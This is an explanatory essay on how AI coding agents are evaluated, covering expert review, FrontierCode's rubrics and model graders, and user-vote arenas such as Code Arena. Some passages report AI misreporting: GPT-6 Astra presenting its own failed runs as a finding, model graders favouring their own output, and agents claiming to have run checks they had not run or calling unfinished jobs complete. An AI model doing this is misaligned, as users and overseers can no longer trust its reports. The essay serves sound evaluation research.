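*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an October round with earlier models. Epoch grades the work by hand against a list of what it would expect from an employee. A model's score is the share of the list it satisfies, and 100% means Epoch could hand the task over. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that the round had 11 tasks, including designing graphics, building interactive data tools and planning research. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, received about as much context as a new employee, and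 had one attempt at each task without help.

GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 led that round with 65% each. Hong and colleagues warn that this doesn't put the models 65% of the way to automation, because they may have satisfied the easier items. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but limited the length of their output so tightly that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about those models' abilities. Each step of its code may have worked as intended, so a test of the code alone could easily have missed a mistake that a researcher who knew the experiment's purpose would catch.

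In November, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. The two are roughly level at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 on the index. October's results also favoured Claude more than the index did. GPT-6 Astra was three points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 on the index but only level with it in the staff's grading.

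Part of the 17-point difference may be luck, especially if the November round was as small as October's. It may also reflect abilities that benchmarks rarely test. Hong found that on research tasks the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by humans, which is a reason for caution about replacing expert reviewers with model graders.

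A model can average 82% even if every piece of its work needs correcting, because one missed item is enough for a task to fall short of the required standard.

The scores also depend on which tasks are included. Epoch dropped a simple chart-making task from the evaluation because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and staff now partly automate that work. Removing tasks that models have mastered keeps the test difficult, but the scores then understate how much of the job AI can do. The averages also don't measure coding ability alone, because only some of the tasks involve programming. The October models did better on well-defined coding and data analysis than on open-ended work.

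Revision doesn't always make a model's work acceptable. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes a pilot in which the researcher Anson Ho asked Claude Opus 4.5 to write an article and gave it about forty comments over two rounds. The revisions fixed some problems and introduced others, and Ho decided that rewriting the article from scratch would be better. This was one person's experience with one article and an older model, but it suggests that expert panels could usefully test revision too. After a rejection, the evaluator could return the comments to the agent and record how many rounds it needs.

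Agents can also improve quickly on work that human experts judge. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports results from the Remote Labor Index, in which human evaluators compare agents' work on freelance projects with a paid professional's. The share of projects on which the best agent did at least as well rose from 2.5% at the benchmark's release to 15.8% with Claude Fable 5. Most of the projects are in fields such as design, video and architecture, so the results provide little evidence about code.

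### The price of a verdict

Evaluators can't reuse human reviews, so each new model adds hours of work. If a review takes 20 minutes, the 343 reviews in the March study took about 114 hours. Adding a sixth model that passed the tests on 60 of the 95 issues would take another 20 hours, while running the hidden tests on its patches would take almost no human time. Cognition tries to reduce this work in FrontierCode by having maintainers write down their standards once.

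Expert review is expensive, which keeps samples small. An evaluator needs about 385 reviews of each agent to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 40% and a 50% acceptance rate at the usual significance level. Giving both agents the same issues would reduce that number somewhat. Even hundreds of reviews by one person reflect only that person's standards. A single maintainer reviewed everything from pytest, so the large gap there may come from the project, the reviewer or both. METR calculated its margins of error as if each patch were independent, so they don't fully capture the effect of having only four reviewers.

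An evaluator with money for extra reviews should use some of it to have two experts judge the same patches. Their raw agreement rate can be misleading because some agreement happens by chance. Two reviewers who each accept 68% of patches at random will agree on 0.68² + 0.32² = 56.5% of them. If they actually agree on 80%, Cohen's kappa is (80 − 56.5)/(100 − 56.5), or 0.54, which is about halfway from chance to perfect agreement.

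A majority vote helps only a little. If each of three reviewers independently has a 68% chance of accepting a good patch, at least two of them will accept it 76% of the time, but this takes three times as many reviews. And if one maintainer consistently prefers short functions while another prefers fewer functions, extra votes will only measure which preference is more common.

Reviewers could instead decide separately, read each other's reasons and then decide again. Someone who had overlooked the copied permission check would probably change their mind once a colleague pointed it out. Reviewers might still disagree about the name of the export function, and an evaluator could then reasonably accept either name.

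## Turning maintainers' judgement into reusable rubrics

A maintainer who rejects an agent's export button because it copies the permission check could write that objection down as a criterion. A program or a model grader could then apply it to any later patch, so the maintainer wouldn't have to repeat it. A rubric is a weighted list of such criteria. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that Cognition built from such rubrics. More than 20 open-source developers wrote 150 tasks for 36 projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task.

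That comes to at least 6,000 hours of expert time, but Cognition has to spend most of it only once. In each round of testing, it runs a model five times on every task, which produces 750 patches. At 20 minutes per review, experts would need 250 hours to judge them, so the rubrics make up for the time spent on them after 24 rounds. Cognition repeats the test at each reasoning-effort setting, which controls how long the model thinks, so 24 rounds might cover only five or six models.

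### From a request to a score

The agent gets the project's code, a short request and the project's guidelines for tests, formatting and style. The requests are about a third as long as those in SWE-Bench Pro, because Lu and colleagues want the agent to infer the maintainer's intent from the information a human contributor would have.

The rubric's author marks each criterion as a blocker or a non-blocker. A blocker is a requirement a maintainer would insist on before merging, such as correct behaviour or acceptable speed. Non-blockers cover qualities like readability, whose absence wouldn't necessarily stop a merge. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the share of all criteria that it meets, with each criterion weighted.

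This invented rubric for the export button shows how the rule treats two patches.

| Criterion | Checked by | Blocker | Weight | Patch A | Patch B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The file contains the filtered rows and no others | Hidden tests | Yes | 30 | Met | Met |
| The old tests and the style checks pass | Commands | Yes | 15 | Met | Met |
| The export calls the existing permission check | Model grader | Yes | 25 | Met | Not met |
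| The agent's own test fails on the old code | Program | Yes | 10 | Met | Met |
| The invoices page could use the same code | Model grader | No | 10 | Not met | Met |
| Names follow the project's conventions | Model grader | No | 10 | Met | Met |
| Score | | | 100 | 90% | 0% |

Patch B meets criteria worth 75 points, but it copied the permission check, so it gets nothing.

FrontierCode reports a pass rate and a score for each model. Suppose an agent tries a task five times and passes every blocker in two of those attempts, which score 90% and 80%. Its pass rate is 2/5, or 40%, and its score is (90 + 80 + 0 + 0 + 0)/5, or 34%. Most of the published results are scores, which can't be higher than the pass rate.

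### Six ways to check a patch

Three of the checking methods are familiar. Hidden tests check the program's behaviour, and commands run the project's build and style checks. For qualities that no test can detect, a language model scores the patch against one written criterion, and the score must reach a set threshold.

Lu and colleagues developed the other three to reduce grading errors. One of them, the reverse-classical check, runs the agent's tests on the original code, where they must fail. A test that only checked whether the orders page loads would pass with or without an export button, so it would not meet this criterion. Lu and colleagues take a failing test as evidence that the agent understood the problem. That is reasonable for a bug fix, since the test has to reproduce the bug. It is much weaker evidence for a new feature, because any test that calls a new function will fail on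 the old code, whatever else it checks.

Scope limits restrict which files a patch may touch, how many lines it may change and, with a model's help, where in a file the changes may go. They catch agents that rewrite unrelated code. But a tight limit can also dictate the design. If the rubric allows changes only on the orders page, an agent that puts the export code in a shared file, so that the invoices page can use it later, will lose all its marks even though its design is better.

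The last method, adaptive grading, handles tests that require a particular name, like the pylint test that needed a function called `get_annotation`. Cognition's tool, mutagent, uses a language model to edit the tests or the application so that they work together. If the hidden test calls `export_orders` and the agent named its function `download_csv`, the model can change the name in the test. The adapted test then runs like any other, but the result depends on how well the model made the edit. If the model also filtered the rows inside the test, it would hide the agent's failure to filter them.

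### A warning printed through two channels

One published task comes from jsonschema, a tool written in C++. The maintainer wants a new function, `LOG_WARNING()`, that adds the prefix "warning:" to a message and always prints it to standard error, the output channel that programs use for problems. The maintainer also wants every warning in the program to use this function. The guidelines explain how to format the code and what kinds of tests to add.

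Some of the existing warnings are several lines long. One blocker requires the agent to send all the lines through a single call:

`LOG_WARNING() << "First line\n" << "Second line\n";`

Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the new function for the first line only and wrote the rest directly to standard error, which C++ calls `std::cerr`:

`LOG_WARNING() << "First line\n"; std::cerr << "Second line\n";`

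Both versions print the same text in the same place. Lu and colleagues object that the second one assumes `LOG_WARNING()` and `std::cerr` will always be the same channel.

This is sound foresight. The new function is useful because it lets the maintainer change how warnings work in one place. If the maintainer later sends warnings to a log file, the second version will put the first line in the file and leave the others on the screen. An agent could also have worked this out from the request, which was to "encapsulate all warning logs".

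Making the criterion a blocker is harder to justify. Nothing in the request suggests that warnings will soon go somewhere else. If they do, the message will be split, which a programmer could fix in minutes. Some maintainers would probably merge the patch with a comment or correct it themselves, yet the scoring rule gives it the same zero as a patch that doesn't compile. The criterion tests foresight, but the penalty looks more like one maintainer's taste. Cognition could check this by asking maintainers of other C++ projects whether they would refuse the patch.

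The answer affects the results because Opus 4.8 consistently made the same choice. In a set of 50 tasks, one disputed blocker can change a model's score by up to two points.

### Trying to cheat the rubric

Before a task enters the benchmark, its author tries to get a passing score with a wrong or incomplete solution, as a lazy or dishonest programmer might. For the export button, the author might delete the column called "bank details" from the file without checking who requested the file. If this passes, the rubric needs another criterion. The author also writes a valid solution that differs from the reference, perhaps one that builds the file on the server instead of in the browser. The rubric is too rigid if that solution fails. Cognition also uses its own agent, Devin, to look for more ways to cheat.

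The author then writes four solutions of different quality, aiming for scores spread from 0% to 100%. If two solutions that the author considers clearly unequal both score, say, 70%, the rubric doesn't capture what makes one better, and the author has to add a criterion or change the weights. An experienced contributor and a Cognition researcher review the finished task, and researchers solve a random sample of tasks themselves to check that the instructions are clear and the grading is fair.

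These steps should remove many careless mistakes, but they are less useful for catching an unusual opinion, because the same person writes the rubric and the four solutions. An author who cares too much about short functions will write a "bad" solution with long ones, and the rubric will rank it last, as intended. The Context's *FrontierCode* (2026), a commentary on the benchmark, argues that the process makes subjective judgement more consistent and easier to trace, but not objective. Traceability is still a real advantage over a maintainer's bare verdict. Anyone who reads the `LOG_WARNING` criterion can disagree with it, and Cognition could make it a non-blocker and recalculate every model's score without running the models again.

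### How far to trust a model grader

A rubric can replace an expert only if the grader applies it roughly as the expert would. Lu and colleagues don't report how often their model grader agreed with the maintainers, so evidence of such agreement has to come from other benchmarks.

Models agree well with people about whether something works or where a failed run went wrong. In both Asuka-Bench and SWE-RPG, human reviewers agreed with more than 90% of the model's judgements they checked.

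Models and people agree less about what is missing or badly designed. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, the engineers noticed low test coverage more often than the investigator agents did, and the models in SWE-PRBench, which saw only the changed lines, missed most of the issues that human reviewers had raised. A rubric makes the grader's job easier because somebody has already decided what to look for. Checking whether a patch calls a named permission function is closer to checking a fact than to reviewing code. A criterion such as "the invoices page could use the same code" is more open to interpretation. None of these studies had a model and a maintainer apply the same design criterion to the same patch.

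High agreement can also be misleading when most patches are bad. If maintainers would accept 13% of the patches for a set of hard tasks, a grader that rejected everything would agree with them 87% of the time. Suppose a better grader also accepts 13% and agrees with the maintainers on 93% of patches. Chance alone would produce 77% agreement, so its Cohen's kappa would be only about 0.7.

Bias is a separate problem, because it can favour one model over another. Hong found that models preferred their own output on Epoch AI's office tasks. A grader with a narrow criterion has less room for favouritism than one that picks the better of two articles, but it might still be more lenient towards code written the way it would write it. Lu and colleagues don't name the model that grades FrontierCode. An evaluator could test for this bias by grading the same patches with models from several companies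 and checking whether each one favours its own company's agent.

Small errors also add up when a patch has to pass every blocker. Suppose a model checks five blockers and wrongly rejects 5% of good work on each. If the errors are independent, a perfect patch will fail about 23% of the time (1 − 0.95⁵). If the model also wrongly accepts 20% of bad work on each blocker, a patch that violates two of the five will pass about 3% of the time (0.2² × 0.95³). Adding blockers makes false fails more common, though it also makes false passes rarer.

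For this reason it matters which errors Cognition managed to reduce. Near the top of their post, Lu and colleagues claim that FrontierCode's false-positive rate is 81% lower than SWE-Bench Pro's. Further down, they claim 81% fewer misclassifications than other leading benchmarks, counting both false positives and false negatives. Datacurve estimates that SWE-Bench Pro has 8% false positives and 25% false negatives. By those figures, the first claim would put FrontierCode's false-positive rate at about 1.5%, but its false-negative rate could be anything. Under the second claim, FrontierCode would misjudge about 3% of all patches if half of them are correct, compared with 16.5% for SWE-Bench Pro. The second would be a much greater achievement, because one would expect roughly the first from a benchmark with many blockers, even if it rejected a good deal of sound work.

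### Version 2.0 and thoroughness

Cognition released FrontierCode 2.0 in October. Its reference solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines on average than those in version 1.1, in codebases that are 25% larger. The tasks come from 55% more repositories, have 43% more blockers, and now include security patches and performance work.

Cognition particularly emphasises a group of criteria that it calls thoroughness. Each is a condition for correct behaviour that nobody stated but that the agent can be expected to infer from the request and the code, such as fixing the same bug in a sibling part of the program. If the accountant complained that the export didn't apply the date filter, a thoroughness criterion might require the agent to make the export apply the search box too.

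These criteria come closer than anything else in the benchmark to measuring whether a coding assistant infers unstated goals. They are also easier to defend than the `LOG_WARNING` blocker, because a patch that fails one of them leaves something broken now. Whoever writes a criterion still has to check that the unstated condition is right. In the OpenRefine task, for instance, the correct fix left the sibling CSV import alone.

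Closer auditing also turned up mistakes in the original human changes. In 80% of the version 2.0 tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, up from 60% in version 1.0. In one case, an auditing agent found a security hole in a project's own code, and Cognition reported it to the maintainers. These corrections make it harder for an agent to succeed by remembering the public fix, but they also complicate the claim that a maintainer would merge a passing patch. If the change the maintainers merged fails the new blockers, the rubric measures what they should have accepted, not what they did accept. Cognition could publish the share of merged changes that pass its rubrics, as METR did when it reported that its panel accepted 68% of merged changes.

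### What the scores show

In June, Claude Opus 4.8 led with 13.4% on Diamond, the 50 hardest tasks. GPT-5.5 scored 6.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 4.7%. The Context recommends that teams choosing an agent consider how low these scores are, not just how the models rank, but a set of the hardest tasks will produce low scores almost by definition. Diamond is part of Main, the 100 hardest tasks, which is part of Extended, the full set of 150. Opus 4.8 scored 34.3% on Main and 51.8% on Extended, while Kimi K2.6, the best open model, scored 16% and 37%. Subtracting one set's results from another's gives approximate scores for each third of the benchmark.

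| Tasks | Claude Opus 4.8 | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest 50 | 13% | 4% |
| Middle 50 | 55% | 28% |
| Easiest 50 | 87% | 79% |

Opus 4.8 wrote patches that met the maintainers' criteria for merging on most of the easiest tasks, so a team whose work resembles those tasks would learn little from the 13.4%.

Claude Fable 5 soon scored 29.3% on the hardest tasks, more than double Opus 4.8's score, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains*. Cognition has since compared eight models on versions 1.1 and 2.0.

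| Model | Version 2.0 | Version 1.1 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 24.3% | 47.0% | 22.7 |
| SWE-2 (Cognition) | 23.9% | 50.0% | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3% | 43.9% | 24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

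The gap between the best and worst models grew from about 11 points to 28. Scores would have dropped somewhat even if no requirement had become harder. If a task's blockers are independent and equally difficult, an agent that passed a share *P* of the tasks will pass *P*^1.43 of them once there are 43% more blockers. If we treat the scores as pass rates, Claude Opus 5.5 should have fallen to about 42% and Kimi K3 to about 31%.

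Opus 5.5 did slightly better than that, and Kimi K3 did far worse. Version 2.0 must contain something especially hard for Kimi K3, which could be the unstated requirements, the larger changes or the security work. The overall score doesn't show which. Cognition has already sorted its criteria into groups, so it could publish a separate pass rate for thoroughness, which would be a much better measure of whether a model infers what users leave out.

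Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score so far on version 2.0, at 49.1%, and came first in the comparison in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). That result used the second-highest reasoning effort and cost $14.19 per task. At maximum effort, the model scored 45.7% and cost $44.70 per task (Aleinikov, 2026, *Claude Fable 5.2*). The 3.4-point difference may be partly chance, but the extra effort tripled the cost and evidently didn't improve the model's judgement about what to include. Extra reasoning didn't reliably help on the phone tasks in *Implicit Intelligence* either.

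Reporting each model at its best setting favours models with more settings. Suppose a model has five equally good settings, each with a true score of 45%, and random variation between runs gives each measurement a standard error of 2 points. The highest of the five scores will average about 47.3%, while an equally capable model with one setting will average 45%. This 2.3-point difference is too small to explain the lead of the top two models in the table, but it is larger than the 0.4-point gap between Muse Wonder 1.0 and SWE-2.

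### Private tasks and a competitor's own model

Cognition keeps the tasks private to keep them out of training data, but it lets other companies have their models evaluated. Agents can still look for the original fix online because the projects are public. From version 1.1, the benchmark distinguishes legitimate internet use from consulting sources that contain the solution, and gives a zero to any run flagged for consulting them, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*.

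Keeping the tasks private also prevents outsiders from checking them. OpenAI was able to expose flaws in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro, even after their makers had screened them, because it could read the prompts and tests. FrontierCode's reviews look more careful than those screenings, but almost everyone who has read its rubrics helped to make them. Cognition could let a few independent engineers inspect a random sample of tasks in confidence and publish their findings.

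Outside checks are especially important because Cognition sells a coding agent and ranks its own model. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) opens with the model's 50.0% on FrontierCode 1.1, within a point of Claude Fable 5.1 at a 64% lower cost. SWE-2 scored far below Fable 5.1 on Terminal-Bench 4 (27.3% to 55.8%), which might suggest that FrontierCode favours SWE-2. However, SWE-2 also beat Fable 5.1 on a benchmark from another company, Datacurve's DeepSWE, by 73.0% to 67.4%.

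SWE-2 then fell from third place to sixth on version 2.0. This is weak evidence that Cognition trained it to suit the old rubrics, because Kimi K3, which Cognition trained further to make SWE-2, lost almost the same number of points. SWE-2 led Kimi K3 by 5.8 points on version 1.1 and by 6.2 on version 2.0, so the benefit of the extra training carried over to the new tasks.

Cognition also published the ranking in which its own model did worse, which makes deliberate favouritism unlikely. The rubrics could still favour SWE-2 unintentionally, because Cognition's researchers approve every rubric and the company also decides what counts as good work when it trains the model. If the two standards have the same quirks, SWE-2 will look better on FrontierCode than it would to other maintainers. A panel like METR's could test this by reviewing patches from SWE-2 and its competitors without knowing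 which model wrote them.

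## Pairwise comparisons by users

A rubric contains only the standards that somebody put into words, and the accountant who asked for the export button might struggle to write one. Few people would think to put "no time zones" in a request, but the accountant can easily choose between an exported file with dates in the company's usual format and one with a time zone after every date. Comparing two files also doesn't require an agreed scale. Two colleagues who would give the same file 6 and 8 out of 10 may still agree that it is better than the other one.

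The drawback is that a choice doesn't show the user's reasons. The accountant may have picked a file for its dates, for its column order, or because it appeared first on the screen. An evaluator therefore needs many votes and a way to keep irrelevant reasons from deciding the result.

### From votes to a ranking

On most voting platforms, a user types a request, and the platform sends it to two models without revealing their names. The user picks the better result, calls it a tie, or says that both are bad. The platform shows which model produced which result only after the user votes, so a company's reputation can't sway the choice.

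If the platform ranked models by the share of votes they won, a model that happened to face weak opponents would come out too high. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952, corrects for this by giving each competitor a strength. If A has strength *a* and B has strength *b*, then

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* − *b*)).

If A and B have equal strengths, A should win 50% of the time, and if A is 0.4 stronger, it should win about 60% of the time. If B is also 0.4 stronger than C, A should beat C about 69% of the time, even if nobody has compared the two. A program finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable.

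Small differences take many votes to detect. If two models are equally good, one model's share of *n* votes will fall within 0.98/√*n* of 50% in 95% of samples. For that margin to be 2 points, *n* must be (0.98/0.02)², or about 2,400. With that many votes, an evaluator has only a 50% chance of distinguishing a true win rate of 52% from 50%. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 4,900 votes. For a true win rate of 60%, about 100 votes give a 50% chance of detection.

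Some votes don't pick a winner. On LMArena's *WebDev Arena*, an early platform for comparing websites written by AI, 7.8% of votes were ties and 18% were "both bad", so getting 2,400 decisive votes would have taken about 3,200 votes in total. The "both bad" votes also show when neither website was good enough, which the models' strengths can't show. Adding 1 to every model's strength leaves all the predictions unchanged, so a ranking doesn't show whether even the best model is good enough to use.

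### Two completions in the editor

*Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) collected votes from developers doing their own work. Its extension for the code editor Visual Studio Code showed two autocomplete suggestions, one above the other. Developers pressed Tab to accept the top one or Shift+Tab to accept the bottom one, and the extension counted each acceptance as a vote. They could also ignore both and keep typing. In three months, 1,642 users cast 11,604 votes on 10 models.

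Users accepted fewer suggestions when they had to wait, so a slow model could have lost votes for reasons unrelated to its code. The extension therefore showed both suggestions only when the slower one was ready. It also paired fast models more often, which cut the median wait from 1.61 seconds to 1.07. Showing both suggestions together makes the comparison of the code fairer, but it leaves out speed, which autocomplete users care about.

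Position was a bigger problem, because users chose the top suggestion 86% of the time even though the extension put the suggestions in random order. Random order keeps this habit from favouring any one model, but the habit can still mask real preferences. For example, the top suggestion would get 86% of votes if 72% of votes went to it automatically and the other 28% depended on merit. A model that people prefer 60% of the time when they compare suggestions would then win only 0.72 × 50% + 0.28 × 60% = 52.8% of the votes.

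Chi and colleagues argue that users' choices weren't automatic, because users took a median of 6 seconds to accept the top suggestion and 9 seconds to accept the bottom one. But 6 seconds is also enough to read the top suggestion and accept it without looking at the other. The models' estimated strengths were close together, ranging from 0.07 for DeepSeek Coder to −0.15 for GPT-4o mini, so the best model would beat the worst only 55% of the time.

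The resulting order barely correlated with the rankings from three standard coding benchmarks (rank correlations between −0.15 and 0.10). It was closer to the coding ranking on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on chat answers (0.62). The researchers attribute this to the kind of work people were doing. Only 18% of it was designing algorithms, which coding benchmarks tend to emphasise. Smaller models generally did better on the benchmarks than with users. The type of task also affected which model won much more often than the programming language did.

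This explanation is plausible, but ten models are too few to establish it. A correlation of 0.10 in a sample this small has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.6 to 0.7, and the models were so close in strength that their order was probably partly due to chance. All ten models are now outdated. According to AIhub (2025), the platform later collected more than 25,000 votes, and two companies used it to test models before releasing them.

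### Running the program before voting

A developer can judge a few lines of autocomplete by reading them, but a whole program is much harder to judge that way. *BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two photo gallery programs. Both look reasonable as code, but when they run, only one produces an attractive grid of pictures. The BigCodeArena platform runs both programs and lets voters click around in them, or change the code and run it again. Like Copilot Arena, it shows the results only when both are ready.

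The platform recorded 14,123 conversations in five months. Most participants came from open-source communities, and 15 volunteer experts added more votes. Zhuo and colleagues kept the 4,731 votes in which the user had run the code and the conversation had at least two turns. Each of the 10 models received at least 700 votes, which is enough to distinguish a 54% win rate from 50%, but not a 52% win rate from 50%. OpenAI's o3-mini and o1-mini ranked highest, followed by Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

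Those models are obsolete too, but another finding should last longer. When the researchers asked language models to predict the human votes, most did substantially better if they were given the results of running the code, such as screenshots, as well as the code itself. A model grader that only reads code may therefore be a poor substitute for users, even if it reads the code more carefully than they do.

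### Building whole web applications

LMArena's WebDev Arena also ran the code, but Willison's *WebDev Arena* points out that it was really a test of React, TypeScript and Tailwind, three popular tools for building web pages. LMArena replaced it with Code Arena, which InfoQ covered in November 2025. According to LMArena's *The Next Stage of AI Coding Evaluation Is Here*, agents now create and edit a project's files over many steps while the user tries the running application. Voters consider whether the application works, is easy to use and matches the request, along with design and taste. LMArena started a new ranking rather than merge votes collected under different conditions.

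The company is now called Arena. According to its *Product Changelog* (2026), Code Arena gained seven categories of web development in May and support for databases and user accounts in July. On December 4, Arena (2026) listed 165 entries, with GPT-6.2 Astra first at 1,854 points and GPT-6.2 Sol second at 1,836. On Arena's scale, a difference of 400 points corresponds to odds of ten to one, so a Bradley–Terry difference of 0.4 is about 70 points. With a lead of 18 points, Astra should beat Sol about 52.6% of the time.

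Claude Fable 5.2 was sixth with 1,771 points, so voters should prefer Astra's application to Fable's in about 62% of comparisons. But Epoch AI's staff graded Fable well above Astra on their own office tasks. Both results may be right, because voters judge only new web applications, and only for a few minutes.

### What a voter can notice in three minutes

*Interaction-as-a-Judge* (Chi, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) studied 6,858 Code Arena votes from July. The median website had 1,540 lines of code, and the median user voted 188 seconds after the agents finished, which is too little time to read two programs of that size. The study excluded votes cast in under one minute or after more than ten, so the typical voter may be faster or slower than this.

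Their attempts to predict the votes also suggest that the code itself matters little. A model trained only on recordings of the websites in use predicted 69.0% of the votes correctly, and adding the code raised this to only about 70%.

This is partly a strength for judging intent. The user knows what the request was for and can react to anything visible in the result, including matters of taste that no rubric would cover. A single vote combines all of these considerations, weighted by how much each matters to that user. A hidden test of the export button might check the rows and the date format, but the accountant would also notice that the button is hard to find.

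The same vote can't show whether a permission check is shared or copied, because both files look the same. BigCodeArena invited voters to rate maintainability separately, but a person who has only run a program has little basis for rating it. Voters also don't see the price. The median cost per task was $5.46 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $1.48 for GPT-6.2 Sol, so a customer who followed the slight preference for Astra would pay 3.7 times as much.

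People may even recognise a hidden drawback and accept it. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), users found a coding agent more helpful than a chatbot and preferred it, although they realised they understood their code less well. That study compared two kinds of tool rather than two agents, but somebody who doesn't understand the export code will have more trouble changing it later. Platforms could learn more about such drawbacks by asking users to vote again after they have requested two or three changes.

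### Comparing whole agent sessions

In 2026, Cognition had users of Windsurf, its code editor, vote on agents doing their real work. Cognition's *Windsurf Arena Mode Leaderboard*, subtitled "The People Want Speed", says that this gives a completely different mix of tasks from a website where people try out requests. Copilot Arena tried to cancel out the effect of speed, but Arena Mode doesn't penalise a model for finishing quickly if its work is good, according to Plushcap's summary of the post, which also reports over 40,000 votes a week.

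Surprisingly, the small, fast Gemini 3 Flash did better than the larger Gemini models. In the final results of Cognition's *Arena Leaderboard* (2026), it scored 953 points and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 937. If the scale is the same as Arena's, this 16-point gap means that Flash would win only about 52% of comparisons with Pro, and the margins of error for the top models were 14 to 19 points. The votes are therefore weak evidence that users prefer the smaller model, but better evidence that they see little benefit in the larger one.

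Voting on a long session is also a lot of work. The user has to supervise two agents, and after the first correction they may need different instructions. Agent Arena, which Arena (2026) launched in June, uses one agent per session and picks its model at random. At launch, it combined five signals:

- whether the user marks the task as a success
- whether the user's praise outnumbers the complaints
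- whether the user accepts the agent's fix after a correction
- how quickly the agent recovers from a failed command
- whether the agent tries to use a tool that doesn't exist

Because each user gets a model at random, a difference in average results is good evidence of a difference between the models. Users don't need to do anything beyond their normal work, which makes large samples possible. One week's data included 160,480 tasks, about a quarter of which were writing or debugging code.

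The first three signals still depend on what users notice. Arena found that agents sometimes present a job as complete when part of it is undone. In October, Arena (2026) compared 27 models across 90,000 sessions and found that even leading models sometimes claimed to have run checks that they hadn't. A user who believes such a claim is likely to mark the task as a success.

A model grader could check the claim against the session record. *AgentLens* (2026) has a model compare two agents' complete records for the same request on one quality at a time, such as test quality or instruction following. The grader also gets a separate review of each agent, partly to make it less likely to favour whichever record comes first. This may catch more than a quick vote would, but the grader lacks the user's own knowledge of what the request was for.

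### The pull of a longer answer

Users may vote for an answer because it is longer and looks more thorough. To measure this, an evaluator can add a term to the Bradley–Terry formula:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* − *b* + *γz*)).

Here *z* is how much longer A's answer is, on a standardised scale, and *γ* is the effect of length on votes. The program estimates *γ* and the strengths together, so the strengths show how the models would compare if their answers were equally long. Arena calls this style control and, according to its *FAQ*, uses Bradley–Terry partly because such terms are easy to add.

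In Copilot Arena, *γ* for length was 0.21, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.11 to 0.32. One unit of extra length was therefore worth almost as much as the 0.22 gap between the best and worst models. Controlling for length and speed reordered some models in the middle of the ranking but didn't change the main groups.

Style control works only if length is irrelevant to quality. Suppose one export function is longer because it handles empty due dates. If users prefer it for that reason, style control will treat part of a real advantage as bias. It also corrects only for the features it measures, and an attractive colour scheme could influence votes just as much as length. LMArena says it measures how changes to its own interface affect voting and compensates for them, but that addresses a different source of bias.

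These biases matter more when companies train models on predicted votes. Chi, Hsu and colleagues trained one coding model to score well with a vote predictor that used only code, and another to score well with one that used only recordings of the finished websites. The second model wrote 35.7% less code, and 88.5% of its websites built successfully, compared with 81.3% for the first. A predictor without access to the finished website may score code higher for looking substantial.

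### Testing ten versions and publishing the best

A company can also raise its score without improving its models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reported that Chatbot Arena let a few favoured companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the one they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most. The Bradley–Terry calculation assumes that the votes are a fair sample of how each model performs, which fails if a company can discard unlucky results. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points, enough to turn an even contest into a 64% win rate. The researchers also entered several private versions and found that choosing the best score could raise a ranking even if the models were identical.

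Luck alone would usually produce a smaller gain. With 1,000 votes, a model's score has a standard error of about 11 points. If ten identical models are scored this way, the highest score will average about 17 points too high, which is close to GPT-6.2 Astra's lead in December. A gain of 100 points would require versions that differ in how much voters like them. Choosing the version voters like most is ordinary product development if they like it for the quality of its answers, but it exploits the ranking if they like it for their length or cheerfulness.

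Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) sets out the current rules. Every company may now test several versions before release. A score from private testing remains preliminary until the public model has enough new votes. If a company puts a model on the ranking early and then releases a different one, Arena removes the listed model until it can retest it. A model needs at least 1,000 votes to be listed.

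Collecting new votes is a good way to correct for luck, because a version that won by chance will probably do worse the second time. The rules don't specify whether the old votes still count, and if they do, they will still inflate the score a little. New votes also can't remove the advantage a company gains by picking the version that best suits the voters' habits. Arena also gives companies conversations from their private tests to help them improve their models. This may make the models better for everyone, but it could also improve their ability to win votes more than their other abilities.

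### Whose preferences decide the ranking

Giving each model a single strength works best if users want roughly the same things. Suppose half the voters are accountants who prefer agent A 80% of the time, and half are programmers who prefer agent B 80% of the time. Each agent wins half the votes, so they rank as equal, although almost everyone has a clear favourite. SWE-WhatIf found a similar pattern with simulated users, where the best agent depended on how fully the user described the work.

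Rankings from real platforms also differ from each other. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came third of 13 models in Cognition's editor, ahead of GPT-5.4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. On Code Arena in December, entries for Sonnet 4.5 ranked 119th and 124th, while entries for the other three ranked between 88th and 107th. The cause is unclear because the platforms differ in their users, their tasks, the software around the models and how they treat speed. For choosing an agent to work in an existing project, the votes from the editor probably deserve more weight.

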